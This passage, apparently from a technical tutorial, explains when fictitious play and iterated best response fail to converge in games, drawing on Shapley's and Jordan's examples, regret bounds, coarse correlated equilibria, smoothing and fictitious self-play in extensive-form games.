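| 2 | (1,2) | 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | (2,2) | 4 | 3, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 0 |
| 4 | (2,3) | 7 | 3, 11, 0 | 1, 6, 7 |
| 5 | (3,3) | 12 | 3, 11, 12 | 1, 6, 19 |
| 6 | (3,1) | 19 | 3, 11, 31 | 20, 6, 19 |
| 7 | (1,1) | 29 | 32, 11, 31 | 49, 6, 19 |
| 8 | (1,2) | 44 | 76, 11, 31 | 49, 50, 19 |

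A stay ends when one count overtakes another, and the count that has to catch up starts further behind each time. At the start of the fifth stay, the row player has played 2 eleven times and 3 never. Seven of those eleven rounds come from the fourth stay. The other four match the row player's three rounds on 1, two of them from the second stay, plus one round to overtake. From the fifth stay on, the length $L_k$ of stay $k$ follows

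$$L_k=L_{k-1}+L_{k-3}+3,$$

where the 3 comes from the single extra rounds needed to overtake. As the stays grow, the 3 stops mattering, and each stay becomes longer than the last by a factor θ that solves $\theta^3=\theta^2+1$. The solution is about 1.466, the number that Shapley also gives. A full lap of six cells takes about $\theta^6\approx 9.9$ times as long as the lap before it.

The averages cannot settle because, by the time a stay ends, it accounts for about 32 per cent of all rounds so far. In the long run, the row player's frequency of action 1 keeps moving between about 0.13 and 0.59, and NashConv stays around 0.28. In matching pennies, where FP converges, the same tie-breaking rule gives stays of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 rounds. After the first two, each stay is two rounds longer than the last, so its share of the history shrinks towards zero.

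Simultaneous IBR cycles through the same six cells forever, spending one round in each. Its averages approach the equilibrium only because the game is symmetric.

Shapley proved that FP fails in a class of 3×3 games with a similar ordering of rewards, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The proof also covers alternating moves and continuous time. He remarked that a game needs both coordination and competition for FP to fail. Here both players want to avoid the three cells where neither gets a reward, and the cycle does avoid them, but the players disagree about the other six.

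### Three players with two actions each

With three players, FP can fail to converge even if each player has only two actions. In a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

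If everyone starts on heads, player 3 is the first to switch, then player 2, then player 1. By then all three are on tails, and they return to heads in the same order. Consider player 1's lead of heads over tails. It reaches zero at the end of one stay, grows during the next two stays, and has to shrink back to zero during the one after that. Each stay is therefore about as long as the previous two combined:

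$$L_k=L_{k-1}+L_{k-2}+2.$$

The first seven stays last 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 24 and 40 rounds. The ratio of each stay's length to the previous one approaches the golden ratio, 1.618. Each player's frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 0.19 and 0.81. The cycle attracts nearby paths, so small differences in the starting point do not matter.

Each player's reward in Jordan's game depends on only one other player, so the game is polymatrix. Fictitious play still fails to converge, because the three rewards do not sum to a constant.

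### Erratic play

Some games have no regular cycle to look for. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games*, added a parameter β to Shapley's game. The column player now loses β when the two numbers match, and the row player earns β for being one step ahead of the column player.

| Rewards (row, column) | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
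| Row plays 1 | 1, −β | 0, 1 | β, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | β, 0 | 1, −β | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | β, 0 | 1, −β |

Setting β to 0 gives Shapley's game. When β is below about 0.618, play typically ends in Shapley's cycle. At that value, multiplying the column player's rewards by 0.618 and then subtracting 0.618 makes the game zero-sum, so FP converges. Between about 0.618 and 0.915, play is erratic, and the players switch back and forth between two actions many times before moving on. Above 0.915, play typically settles into a different six-cell cycle, in which each player tries to stay one step ahead of the other.

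In a sequel with the same main title, *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2009), van Strien and Sparrow proved that play can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to different sequences of play. This remains true if any of the rewards change slightly. Their simulations suggest that, for some values of β in the erratic range, almost every starting point leads to chaos.

An arbitrarily small change in rewards can thus stop play from converging, but NashConv still becomes small if the game is close to zero-sum. If the sum of the two players' rewards is at most δ in absolute value in every cell, the argument for zero-sum polymatrix games still works with an error term, and NashConv under continuous-time FP eventually falls to 2δ or arbitrarily close to it.

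Wu and colleagues give a test for 3×3 games that requires only linear algebra. The test uses three numbers for each player, possibly negative, that add up to 1 and would make the opponent indifferent among all three actions. If both players' solutions contain a negative number, neither is a valid policy, and continuous-time FP converges. In Shapley's game both solutions are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the test is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive for rock-paper-scissors, although FP converges there.

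### A coordination game that defeats fictitious play

Shapley's and Jordan's games have no pure equilibrium for play to settle on. Foster and Young showed that FP can fail to converge even in games with many pure equilibria, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (working paper 1996, journal article 1998).

In one example, two groups of academics each announce a doctrine, A, B or C, in one of two versions. They earn 24 each if they agree completely and 6 each if they choose different versions of the same doctrine. If they choose different doctrines, the group one step ahead in the order A, B, C, A earns 18 and the other earns nothing. Two further actions only set up the start. The best response is always to copy the other group, so every complete agreement is an equilibrium and one-at-a-time IBR reaches one on the first move.

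Under simultaneous FP, both groups start with different versions of doctrine A. Each then switches to the other's version, so they still disagree. Over two such rounds, either version of A would earn a group 24 + 6 = 30 against the other group's play, while either version of B would earn 36. Eventually both groups switch to different versions of B in the same round. The disagreements last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before.

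This failure ends for good if the players agree even once by accident. Foster and Young therefore built a more robust example, in which two riders choose among seven or more pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. The riders most want to sit side by side, but under FP they can chase each other around the circle forever.

Foster and Young's remedy is for each player to forget old rounds and respond to a random sample of at most half of the rounds remembered. In coordination games, this leads to a pure equilibrium with probability one. Forgetting alone is not enough, because in some 2×2 coordination games, players who miscoordinate in the first round get stuck, however long their memory.

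### Why a better update rule does not solve the problem

It is natural to suspect that best responses are to blame for the cycling, and that a gentler rule would avoid it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the difficulty lies in what each player knows. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's update depends on everyone's current policies and that player's own reward function $u_i$, but not on anyone else's reward function:

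$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i).$$

An uncoupled rule that is deterministic and smooth, runs in continuous time, and has no memory beyond the current policies cannot reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium. This theorem also assumes that the equilibrium attracts nearby policies at an exponential rate. It doesn't cover exact FP, because best responses jump, but Shapley's and Jordan's examples already show that exact FP fails to reach an equilibrium in some games.

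Jordan's game gives a short proof. If player 3 earns slightly more for differing from player 1 on heads than on tails, then at the new equilibrium player 1 plays heads with a probability $y$ slightly different from ½, because this makes player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. The other two players still play heads with probability ½. Adjusting player 3's rewards can produce any $y$ near ½.

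Player 1's rewards are the same in all these games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's strategy in the same way in each. To stop at the new equilibrium, the rule must keep player 1's strategy fixed at $(y,½,½)$. It therefore also keeps that strategy fixed at this point in the original game, where $y$ is not an equilibrium probability and player 1 should move back to ½.

The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The matrix of derivatives of the rule at the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. An equilibrium attracts at an exponential rate only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when they add up to zero.

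The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that uses every player's rewards, since such a rule can compute the equilibrium and move straight to it. A program that trains all the players has this information, although IBR and FP don't use it. The obstacle for such a program is the amount of computation needed to find the equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's own rewards determine the other's, so uncoupled rules can succeed.

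### Search, memory and tests of beliefs

The theorem also does not rule out random experimentation by players with some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that remembering two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability one whenever the game has one. Under one such rule, each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Play stops changing once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, note that remembering only one round is not enough in general.

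Players can also test a hypothesis about the others' policies by responding to it and picking a new one at random when the evidence contradicts it. In Foster and Young's version, play stays close to equilibrium most of the time but keeps leaving it. Related methods test regret instead, so players do not need to see the others' actions.

Extra internal state, such as a forecast of future rewards, can help a learning rule converge even without randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2025) shows that for almost every game with an equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some uncoupled rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby. It also constructs pairs of games for which any such rule that works in one must fail in the other, so a designer would have to fit the rule to the game.

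None of these methods is fast in every game. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed ε, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium, even when each player has only two actions. Random search for a pure equilibrium is impractical in a game as large as Diplomacy.

### How common cycling is

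Games with random rewards give a rough idea of how often IBR cycles. If every reward is an independent draw without ties, the average number of pure equilibria is exactly one, whatever the game's size. But about 37 per cent of large random games have none, and one-at-a-time IBR never stops in those games.

Two players who take turns best-responding often miss a pure equilibrium even if one exists. In a game with randomly drawn payoffs and $n$ actions per player, each response is equally likely to be any of the mover's $n$ actions. Play stops at an equilibrium if the mover repeats their last action, and enters a loop if they return to an earlier one. A loop becomes more likely than a stop as the number of used actions grows. Play therefore reaches an equilibrium in about 77 per cent of games with three actions each, 48 per cent with ten and 17 per cent with a hundred. For large $n$, the probability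 is roughly $\sqrt{\pi/n}$.

FP does better than this might suggest. *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2020) compared it with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which has produced superhuman poker programs. In a one-shot game, CFR chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets and, like FP, outputs the average policy. Ganzfried drew all rewards at random between 0 and 1 and measured ε, the most that any single player could gain by deviating. Each figure below is an average over at least 10,000 games, with 10,000 iterations per game (1,000 for the largest games).

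| Players | Actions each | Average ε, CFR | Average ε, FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (zero-sum) | 10 | 0.0028 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.0596 | 0.0557 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0832 | 0.0666 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0351 | 0.0330 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0663 | 0.0545 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0635 | 0.0434 |

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) did better than fictitious play (FP) in the larger zero-sum games, while FP did as well as CFR or better in all the others. FP's advantage was small in most cases, and both methods had much larger errors as players and actions were added.

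These averages put a limit on how many games cycle, but do not give the exact number. In two-player games with three actions, the average ε is 0.0008, so fewer than one game in a hundred can have an ε of 0.1 or more, and games like Shapley's must be rare at that size. With five players and five actions, the average is 0.0545, which is too high to be caused by only a few games with a high ε.

FP's ε depends on a game's structure as well as its size. Ganzfried also tested five-player games from standard families, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. FP's average ε was about 0.00002 in congestion games, where theory guarantees convergence, and 0.023 in games whose rewards were as negatively correlated across players as is possible with five players.

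Ganzfried then restarted FP from random policies in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 2, a loss 1 and a tie nothing. This game belongs to Shapley's class after relabelling. Of 100,000 starts, 33,403 reached an ε below 0.0001. In Foster and Young's doctrines game, only 182 of 100,000 did.

The result for rock-paper-scissors is less encouraging than it looks. If the two players' random starting policies lead both to the same first response, which happens a third of the time, they choose the same action in every later round. Their average policies approach the equilibrium, where each player's expected payoff is 1 per round, but every round is a tie with a payoff of 0. The three drivers under simultaneous FP similarly always ended up on the same road.

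### Signs of cycling in a training log

Under FP, the clearest sign of cycling is how long play stays in one place before switching. If each stay is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, the averages will not settle. That factor is about 1.47 in Shapley's game, 1.62 in Jordan's and 5 in the doctrines game. The switches are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis. Trained responses are never exactly identical, so the stays have to be found by comparing how the policies act in a fixed set of situations.

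A short run may contain too few switches to show whether play is cycling. The first 100 rounds of Shapley's game contain only seven, and just before a switch, the latest response has stayed the same for about a third of the run so far. Someone watching only that response could easily conclude that training had converged.

NashConv distinguishes slow convergence from cycling more reliably, provided it can be computed. On a log-log plot, it keeps falling in a slowly converging run, even at a rate as slow as $t^{-1/4}$, but levels off in a cycling run. A plateau is evidence of cycling only if it lasts at least one full cycle, which in Shapley's game means continuing for about ten times as many rounds.

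Comparing saved averages can also reveal a cycle if they are saved at suitable intervals. In Ganzfried's rock-paper-scissors game, one player's frequency of the second action was 0.598 after 100,000 rounds and 0.060 after a million. The same comparison would miss the cycle in Shapley's original game, because each lap of the cycle there multiplies the number of rounds by 9.9, so the averages at successive powers of ten look almost the same. Saving the averages each time the number of rounds doubles avoids this problem.

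Under IBR, cycling shows up as a return to earlier behaviour, and the latest policy may lose to one it replaced long ago. Different results from different starting points are weaker evidence of cycling, since a potential game can have several equilibria and FP may converge to any of them. Logging the joint actions also helps, because the averages alone do not show whether players miscoordinate in every round.

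## What averaging guarantees in every finite game

Fictitious play never settles in Shapley's game, but over a long run neither player would have done noticeably better by choosing one fixed action throughout. With some changes to the procedure, the same is true for every player in any finite game, so the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs).

The record of joint play is an ε-CCE whenever every player's regret per round is at most ε, so we only need to show that each player's total regret $R_i^T$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

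### Regret in continuous time

Anthony and colleagues prove this for continuous-time FP with any number of players. Let $u_i^t(a)$ be the reward that action $a$ would bring player $i$ against what the others are doing at time $t$, and let $U_i^t(a)$ be the total of these rewards from time 0 to time $t$. A player who best-responds to the others' joint average chooses the action with the highest total so far. Call this response $b_i^t$. (Before time 1 there is little history to respond to, so play is arbitrary.)

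The highest total grows at the rate at which the leading action is earning, and the player is playing the leading action:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\max_a U_i^t(a)=u_i^t(b_i^t).$$

A change of leader does not break this equation, because the old and new leaders have equal totals at the moment of the switch. Adding up both sides from time 1 to time $T$ gives

$$\max_a U_i^T(a)-\max_a U_i^1(a)=\int_1^T u_i^t(b_i^t)\,dt.$$

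The right-hand side is what the player earned in that period. The total reward of the best fixed action has therefore grown by as much as the player's since time 1, so the player's total regret is still what it was at time 1. That regret is at most the difference between the game's highest and lowest rewards, so the average regret, which is the total divided by $T$, tends to zero as $T$ grows.

The proof does not depend on how the other players choose, so a player who follows continuous-time FP has no regret in the long run even if nobody else follows it.

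The two-player result goes back further, to *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes* (Monderer, Samet and Sela, 1997), which showed that under continuous-time FP a player's average past reward approaches the reward the player expects from the next best response, so the player has no regret in the limit. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (Ostrovski and van Strien, 2013) spelled out that joint play then converges to the set of CCEs. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) had already noted that the argument extends to more than two players if they respond to the joint average.

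Responding to the joint average of the opponents' play can give a different result from responding to the product of their separate averages. Suppose two opponents always make the same choice, both left in half the rounds and both right in the other half. A third player can bet that they will match, which pays 1 if correct, or that they will differ, which pays 1.5 if correct. The product of the separate averages makes a match and a mismatch equally likely, so betting on a mismatch looks better, at 0.75 against 0.5. A player who responds to the product therefore earns nothing in any round. A player who responds to the joint average bets on a match and earns 1 every round. In polymatrix games, the two averages lead to the same best responses.

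### Why ordinary fictitious play can keep its regret

A program runs FP in separate rounds, and then the guarantee fails. The three drivers who update simultaneously show how. They all take road A in five rounds out of eight, at a cost of 5 each, and road B in the other three, at a cost of 6 each. Their average cost is

$$\tfrac58\cdot5+\tfrac38\cdot6=5.375.$$

A driver who had always taken A would have shared it with the other two in five out of every eight rounds and had it alone in the rest, for an average cost of $\tfrac58\cdot5+\tfrac38\cdot1=3.5$. Always taking B would also have cost $\tfrac58\cdot2+\tfrac38\cdot6=3.5$. Each driver's regret is therefore 1.875 per round and does not shrink as the run gets longer. The joint play is far from a CCE, even though NashConv computed from the drivers' separate averages tends to zero.

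The drivers' run depends on both drivers breaking ties the same way, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a two-player example without ties. The players earn 1 and √2 if both choose left, √2 and 1 if both choose right, and nothing if their choices differ. Because √2 is irrational, no record of past play can make a player exactly indifferent. If their choices differ in the first round, they always switch in the same rounds and never choose the same action. Their regret stays at or above 0.58 per round.

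The difference from continuous time lies in the rounds in which the leading action changes. In round $t$ a player uses the action that led before the round, and by the end of the round another action may lead. Comparing the two gives a bound on total regret:

$$R_i^T\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i^t(b_i^{t+1})-u_i^t(b_i^t)\big].$$

This holds because $b_i^{T+1}$, the action that leads after round $T$, had a total before that round no higher than the leader's at the time. The highest total therefore rises by at most $u_i^T(b_i^{T+1})$ in round $T$, and the same argument bounds the rise in every earlier round.

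Every term in the sum is zero unless the player is about to switch, so regret can accumulate only through switches. The drivers switch in three rounds out of four, but in Shapley's game each stay is longer than the last, so switches become rare. After 74 rounds of the run described earlier, the row player has earned 46 and could have earned 49 with the best fixed number. The column player has earned 28 and could have earned 32. Their regrets, 3 and 4, equal the number of switches each player's record has triggered. The joint play is already a 0.054-CCE and gets closer to an exact CCE as the run continues, while NashConv levels off.

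Fudenberg and Levine stated the general principle in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995) that ordinary FP has almost no regret if it switches actions infrequently. Anyone running FP can therefore check the log for how often play switches. A run that cycles slowly is probably approaching a CCE, but one that switches every few rounds may not be.

Smaller steps do not stop the flipping. In discrete rounds, all three drivers keep overshooting a 5/8 frequency of A together. In continuous time, their frequency of A reaches 5/8 and stays there, because each driver is then indifferent and can randomise independently.

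### How smoothing restores the guarantee

Stochastic FP replaces the best response with a smooth one. The player chooses the probabilities $p$ that maximise average past reward plus an entropy bonus,

$$b_i^t=\arg\max_p\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,\frac{U_i^t(a)}{t}+\tau H(p)\Big],\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when a player is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. The solution assigns each action $a$ a probability proportional to $\exp\big(U_i^t(a)/(t\tau)\big)$.

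The proof for continuous time changes only slightly. Instead of the highest total, follow the highest total with the bonus included,

$$F(t)=\max_p\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,U_i^t(a)+t\,\tau H(p)\Big].$$

It grows at the rate $\sum_a b_i^t(a)\,u_i^t(a)+\tau H(b_i^t)$, which is what the player is earning plus the current bonus. A fixed action has no entropy, so $F(T)$ is at least as large as the total of the best fixed action. Adding up from time 1 to time $T$ therefore gives

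$$R_i^T\le \text{constant}+\tau\int_1^T H(b_i^t)\,dt\le\text{constant}+T\,\tau\log n.$$

Regret per unit of time thus falls to $\tau\log n$ or below, so continuous-time stochastic FP converges to the set of ε-CCEs with ε at most $\tau\log n$. This is the second many-player theorem of Anthony and colleagues.

For example, a player in Colonel Blotto who divides ten coins among three fields has 66 actions. With τ = 0.05, the bound is $0.05\times\log 66\approx0.21$. Rewards in the version that Anthony and colleagues used run from −1 to 1, so this allows a regret of about a tenth of the range. The middle expression in the bound is often much smaller, because it depends on how random the responses were. If they were as random as an even choice among five actions, ε would be at most $0.05\times\log5\approx0.08$. The entropy of the responses is easy to record during training.

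Smoothing also works in discrete rounds, which is its main advantage over ordinary FP. Adding one more round to a long history changes a smooth response only a little, so it matters less that the response is always one round out of date. If a player's rewards span a range $D$, the delay adds at most $D^2/(8\tau t)$ to the regret in round $t+1$. Regret per round is then at most

$$\tau\log n+\frac1T\Big[D+\frac{D^2(1+\log T)}{8\tau}\Big].$$

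In the Blotto example, the terms following $\tau\log n$ total about 0.08 after 1,000 rounds. A smaller $\tau$ lowers the eventual limit but makes these terms larger, so the run takes longer to approach it.

At first, the three drivers' smooth responses are nearly deterministic, so they still share a road most of the time. Each round shifts the comparison between the roads by 3 or 5 divided by the number of rounds so far. After about a hundred rounds, this shift is smaller than τ = 0.05, and the drivers begin to randomise. If each independently chooses A with a probability close to 5/8, the average cost is about 3.5, which is no more than the cost of always taking the same road.

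The discrete guarantee also predates the work on Diplomacy. Fudenberg and Levine showed that a player using an exponential rule of this kind earns nearly as much as the best fixed action would have earned, whatever the opponents do. Monderer and colleagues proved that average rewards in smooth discrete FP, as in continuous-time FP, match the player's expectations.

Letting τ shrink can remove the remaining regret, but only if it shrinks slowly enough. If τ falls like $t^{-\gamma}$, the regret due to smoothing falls like $T^{-\gamma}$ and the regret due to the delay falls like $T^{\gamma-1}$. Both vanish if γ is between 0 and 1, and they fall at the same rate when γ is ½. Benaïm and Faure (2011), in *Consistency of vanishing smooth fictitious play*, proved that regret vanishes when τ shrinks slowly enough. They also gave an example in matching pennies in which τ falls like $1/t$ and the player's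 regret never disappears.

Experiments on three-player Blotto are consistent with the theory. Anthony and colleagues ran ordinary and smoothed FP from ten random starting policies. In two of the ten runs, ordinary FP levelled off early, far from a CCE. All ten smoothed runs stayed near the distance from a CCE expected from the smoothing itself.

### A property of joint play

A CCE is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions, and it may no longer be a CCE if each player randomizes independently with the same probabilities. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossroads and each can go or wait. A driver who goes while the other waits earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and both lose 10 if they crash. A traffic light that alternates who goes is a CCE because following it earns each driver ½ on average, while always waiting would earn 0 and always going would cause a crash half the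 time.

If the light is removed and each driver independently goes with probability ½, they crash a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter of the time, so each driver's average reward falls to −2.25. Each driver still goes as often as with the light, but no longer knows when it is safe to go.

The same loss occurs in Shapley's game. After 74 rounds, the players' average payoffs are 0.62 and 0.38. If they instead drew their actions independently, based on how often each player chose each action in those rounds, their expected payoffs would be 0.41 and 0.35.

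How a training run stores its result therefore matters. A network that predicts each player's actions separately keeps the action frequencies but loses the correlations between players, as Anthony and colleagues point out about one of their own methods. Sampling all players' policies from the same past iteration preserves these correlations. In zero-sum polymatrix games the correlations can be dropped, because the separate frequencies of a CCE already form a Nash equilibrium.

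Even a CCE can be unreasonable, because it can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the others do, and no Nash equilibrium uses one. To adapt an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk to the road game, let each driver also have the option of paying a toll of 0.4 before going left or right. Paying is always worse than taking the same side for free. Suppose a roadside signal shows "pay and go left" to both drivers half the time and "pay and go right" the other half. Drivers who obey always pass each other and earn 0.6. A driver who committed in advance to going left for free would earn only 0.5, so this is a CCE.

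The driver would do better to look at the signal, take the side it shows and skip the toll. A CCE allows this because it only rules out gains from commitments made in advance. The stricter notion of **correlated equilibrium** does not allow it, because it requires that no player can gain by switching actions after learning which action the arrangement assigns them. Low regret of the kind FP achieves does not guarantee a correlated equilibrium.

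Exact FP can play a strictly dominated action only in its arbitrary first round, because such an action is never a best response. Under smooth FP with τ = 0.05, going left with the toll is about 3,000 times less likely than going left without it. The weakness of the CCE matters more for someone who measures only the distance to one, because a small distance is little evidence that the actions are sensible. It also matters when best responses are approximate, because they may include dominated actions that exact ones would exclude.

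### When cycling pays more than equilibrium

A run that ends in a cycle does not find a Nash equilibrium, but the players may do better than they would at one. In Shapley's game, the equilibrium gives each player an average of 1/3 per round. In each round of the cycle, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, so their averages add up to 1. In the long run, each player's average moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, which is always above 1/3.

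Ostrovski and van Strien show that this does not depend on the cycle's timing. When a player has no regret in the long run, their average reward approaches the most that any fixed action could have earned against the opponent's past play. For the row player in Shapley's game, that maximum is the frequency of the column player's most-played action. With three actions, this frequency is at least 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when the column player uses all three equally often.

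The argument extends to the family of games that van Strien and Sparrow studied, with β between 0 and 1. The equilibrium gives $(1+\beta)/3$ to the row player and $(1-\beta)/3$ to the column player. Whatever the opponent has done, the rewards of a player's three actions average to this amount, so the best action earns at least as much. Both players therefore do better than at the equilibrium as long as their averages stay away from it, even when play is chaotic. For some value of β, there is also a cycle along which both players earn more than at the equilibrium at every moment. The Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in these games, so players earn more under FP here by ending up outside the set of correlated equilibria.

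When FP cycles, both players can do worse than at equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien searched random 3×3 games and found one in which FP settles into an eight-step cycle that gives the players about −0.5 and −0.25, while the equilibrium gives both 0. Such games were hard to find. They conjecture that, with rewards between 0 and 1, games in which the equilibrium beats typical FP play for both players make up at most one per cent of all games of a given size. The conjecture covers two-player games with a single equilibrium that uses every action, so it gives little guidance about a game like Diplomacy.

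The sequence of play also does not show whether a cycle is good for the players, because adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action changes a player's rewards but not the sequence. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that every game in the class they study can be modified in this way so that both players get higher rewards under FP than at the equilibrium. Comparing a cycling run with an equilibrium therefore requires measuring the rewards directly.

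### How far the averages can be from a Nash equilibrium

For two players there is also a guarantee about the separate averages, though a weak one. Conitzer (2009), in *Approximation guarantees for fictitious play*, proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages after $r$ rounds of FP form an ε-Nash equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{r+1}{2r}.$$

The action a player chose in round $k$ was a best response to the opponent's first $k-1$ rounds, so no other action does better against those rounds. Against the remaining $r-k+1$ rounds, another action can do better by at most 1 per round. The chosen action therefore falls short of the best response to all $r$ rounds by at most $(r-k+1)/r$ per round on average. A player who draws one of the $r$ actions at random falls short by at most the average of these bounds, $(r+1)/(2r)$.

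This gives 0.55 after ten rounds, 0.505 after a hundred, and never less than 0.5. If a player can gain half the range of rewards by deviating, play is far from equilibrium. With more than two players, the same reasoning limits what a player could gain against the others' joint record, but not against opponents who draw independently from their separate averages, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

The bound also requires both players to average over the same number of rounds. If one may stop earlier than the other, Conitzer recommends giving later rounds less weight, using $1/(i-1)$ for the action from each round $i$ after the first. If the opponent stops within $R$ rounds, this guarantees an ε of $1-1/(2+\ln R)$, which is already about 0.85 for $R=100$.

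Longer runs do not give better results in the worst case, even though players with finitely many actions must eventually repeat them. Goldberg, Savani and colleagues (2011) showed this in *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* by constructing two-player games in which each player has $4n$ actions and ε stays close to ½ forever, approaching ½ as $n$ grows.

In these games both players always choose the same action. They work through the list once and then keep looping through its second half. Each new action earns almost 1 against most of those played recently, so the players switch to it. They play each action slightly longer than the one before, so the most recent $n$ or so actions make up nearly the whole record, but no single action makes up much of it. Two players who draw independently from that record rarely pick the same action. Usually the one who picks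 the later action earns about 1 and the other earns nothing, so each expects about ½. The latest best response would earn nearly 1.

In this construction, the separate averages are about as bad as Conitzer's bound permits, but the players do much better during the run. Once they move past the first $n$ actions, they always match, so their payoff is 1 in every round. This is about twice the payoff of the game's mixed equilibrium over the second half of the list, which is about ½. The stays keep getting longer, so switches become rare and the joint play approaches a CCE.

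Such games are unusual. Conitzer found that FP normally does much better than the bound on random games, as Ganzfried's later experiments confirmed.

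## Extending the procedures to games with many states

The convergence results for one-shot games also cover games with many moves if an "action" means a complete plan, with one move for every situation the player might face. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. A player with 30 decision points and two moves at each has more than a billion plans, although 30 probabilities are enough to describe a policy. A program that runs FP in a large game therefore has to average policies one decision point at a time.

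### Averaging over a game tree

Suppose a player wants an even mixture of two policies. At one decision point, the first policy plays *a* and the second plays *b*. If the other players allow it, the first policy always reaches this point, while the second reaches it only a quarter of the time. Averaging the two policies at this point alone would give *b* a probability of ½.

That is the wrong answer. A player who tosses a coin before the game and then follows one policy throughout arrives with the first policy half the time and with the second an eighth of the time. On arrival, the probability of *b* is therefore

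$$\frac{1/8}{1/2+1/8}=0.2.$$

In general, let $x_\pi(s)$ be the product of the probabilities that policy π gives to the player's own moves on the way to decision point $s$. Mixing π with weight $1-\lambda$ and β with weight λ gives

$$\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,x_\beta(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)}{(1-\lambda)\,x_\pi(s)+\lambda\,x_\beta(s)}.$$

The formula omits the probabilities of the other players' moves and of chance events because they multiply every term by the same factor. It requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done, so only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's decision points.

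Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, used this as the averaging step of FP, with β as the latest best response and λ = 1/(t+1). The resulting procedure produces the same play as FP over complete plans, so it converges in the same games, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Computation per iteration grows with the number of states, not the number of plans.

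Heinrich and colleagues also tested the unweighted average, which Hendon and colleagues had proposed in 1996. They ran the weighted and unweighted versions five times each, with 400,000 iterations per run, on Leduc hold'em, a two-player poker game with six cards. The unweighted version stayed noisy, while the weighted one came much closer to equilibrium in every run.

A program that stores past policies can get the right weights without the formula by drawing one past policy at the start of each game and following it to the end. Drawing a new one at every move would produce the unweighted average instead. With three or more players, drawing separately for each player gives the product of their average policies, while drawing one past iteration for all players gives the joint average.

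### Fictitious self-play

Visiting every state in each iteration is too slow in a large game, so Heinrich and colleagues also developed fictitious self-play, a version that learns from sampled games. In each iteration, the players generate games using a mixture of their average policies and latest best responses. Each player then learns an approximate best response from the games played against the others' averages, using a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from recorded moves and rewards. Finally, each player updates their average policy by counting the actions they took while following their best responses.

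Counting applies the reach weights automatically, since a policy that seldom reaches a decision point adds little to the counts there. The counts are unbiased only if every past response plays the same number of games against the same opponents. Heinrich and colleagues instead sample against the opponents' current averages, which concentrates the data on likely situations. This introduces some bias, which they expect to fade as the averages change more slowly.

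Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that the theory still holds for approximate best responses if their errors vanish in the long run. The 2015 paper left open whether a fixed amount of learning per iteration can make the errors vanish. One reason for optimism is that the average strategy each response is trained against changes slowly. In a two-player zero-sum game, adding one more response to the average after 100 rounds makes an existing best response worse by at most about one per cent of the range of rewards, so learning can continue from the previous response.

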